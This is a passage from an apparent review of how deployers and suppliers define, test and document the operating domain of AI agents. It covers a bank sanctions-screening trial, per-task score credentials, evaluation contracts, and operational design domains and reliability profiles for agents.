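The alternative is for each integrator to define and test a range for its own product, without one for the model itself. Hsu and colleagues defend this approach for finance. They treat an agent with read-only access in a test environment as posing a different risk from the same product with live credentials, so a supplier's assessment is useful evidence but not sufficient. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) similarly proposes that developers turn a general-purpose model into a "Job Performer" by specifying its workplace, including the documents it can consult, the tools it can use and the approvals it needs.

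An AI system can fail because of the software around its model. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a trial at a Vietnamese bank of an agent that checks new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent did not affect real decisions during the trial. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches, because a misconfigured rule for converting names to the Latin letters used on the list dropped the accents and other marks from Vietnamese names. No statement of the language model's operating range could have revealed this fault, since it was in the surrounding software. Finding it required testing the whole system on Vietnamese names.

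Leaving everything to integrators has drawbacks, however. A small firm may have no labelled examples of its own, like the small hospitals that could not retrain a sepsis model, and thousands of firms would repeat similar tests. *Beyond Task Completion* (2025) suggests reducing this work by having an auditor agent read an agent card and design tests from it. But if the card does not mention languages, the auditor may not test them either.

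Suppliers could help by publishing separate results for each kind of task. *AgentDID* (2026) proposes a signed credential for this purpose. Its sample gives an agent an overall score of 0.785, which is the plain average of 0.82 for planning, 0.75 for shopping on websites, 0.68 for work in an operating system and 0.89 for lateral thinking. If nine-tenths of an integrator's tasks involved an operating system and the rest involved shopping, the expected score would be

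0.9 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 0.75 ≈ 0.69.

The credential also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the test data. An integrator can use the hash to confirm that it has the right data, but cannot work out what the data contain from the hash alone.

Even so, the calculation assumes that the integrator's operating-system tasks resemble those in the benchmark. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) examines what evidence would settle six common claims about agents. For the claim that an evaluation shows an agent catches excessive access rights, the required evidence is the exact agent and tool version, a comparison with a trivial baseline and a repeatable run. The paper lists transfer to a new deployment or data source as something this evidence cannot establish.

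### The domain as part of the claim

Lin, Guo and colleagues argued in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (September 2026) that the conditions of use are "part of the claim itself", not a qualification to add after an evaluation. Their main example is automated driving. A crash count alone cannot show which company's cars are safer, because one company may drive more miles or choose easier streets. A study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars improved on a simple count by comparing crashes with a human benchmark, but its conclusions apply only to the conditions it matched.

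Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that starts with the claim. Evaluators first define the ability, then the measure, the number of opportunities to fail, the conditions of use, how the data were produced, and the comparison. They also ask who controls the data, because the company with the best records usually has an interest in the result.

On this view, the claim "the model reads invoices with 97% accuracy" is incomplete until it includes the languages, layouts and lengths. The argument is conceptual and comes without experiments, and Lin and colleagues leave open how well the contract would transfer beyond driving. For average scores, though, it follows from arithmetic, because the invoice reader has no single accuracy until someone specifies the mix of invoices. The argument also weakens the case for omitting a range because a model was trained broadly. A supplier who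 claims that a model works on everything needs evidence that covers every language and format.

### Operational design domains for agents

Several proposals from 2026 give language-model agents something like the operational design domain (ODD) of a vehicle. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) defines an ODD as a certified subset of possible conditions, and any action outside it cancels the guarantees that depend on it. The subset depends on what a system is allowed to do as well as what it can do. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at hours when hospital policy forbids it.

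Tuan and Sanyal's "operational envelope" also mostly describes what an agent is permitted to do. It lists the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the safety rules, the regulations and the degree of autonomy. In their example, a compliance agent may report suspicious transactions but not approve loans. The envelope has no separate field for the kinds of input the agent handles well, such as the languages in which customers' names are written.

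Tuan and Sanyal also generate tests from a formal description of an industry's rules. In a pilot, these tests covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for tests built around invented users. The advantage over simpler prompting was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The most detailed proposal comes from Hsu and colleagues, whose "Agent Reliability Profile" was still a working draft in September 2026. They write the scope of a deployment D as

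S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C),

where T is the degree of autonomy, O the ODD, A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and forbidden kinds of action, and C the controls around the agent. The ODD includes the use case, data, customers and jurisdiction, and the draft lists 52 candidate use cases. A profile must also contain an out-of-scope statement and a list of changes that cancel it, such as a new model version.

The draft separates design from evidence more clearly than a vehicle's ODD does. At Level 1, the institution compiles a profile from documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3 an independent assessor does so. Each entry shows whether it comes from a measurement, a setting, a document or someone's statement. The draft does not require a profile to state how often each kind of case occurred in the tests, although the list of test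 scenarios in the supporting files might show this.

An agent must also recognise when it has left its domain and then stop, refuse or ask for help. A market-research agent should refuse to handle margin calls, which are demands that an investor add money to cover possible losses. Such a request is fairly easy to recognise, but a gradual increase in customers who write in Vietnamese would be harder to notice, because no single message is out of place.

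For a platform on which employees build agents for any purpose, Hsu and colleagues replace the profile with a ceiling on the data, actions and autonomy available to any agent. A single profile for all the agents "would be too broad to bind anything". Engineers can enforce the ceiling in software and test it by trying to break it. The ceiling covers only containment, so the quality of each agent's work still needs its own evidence.
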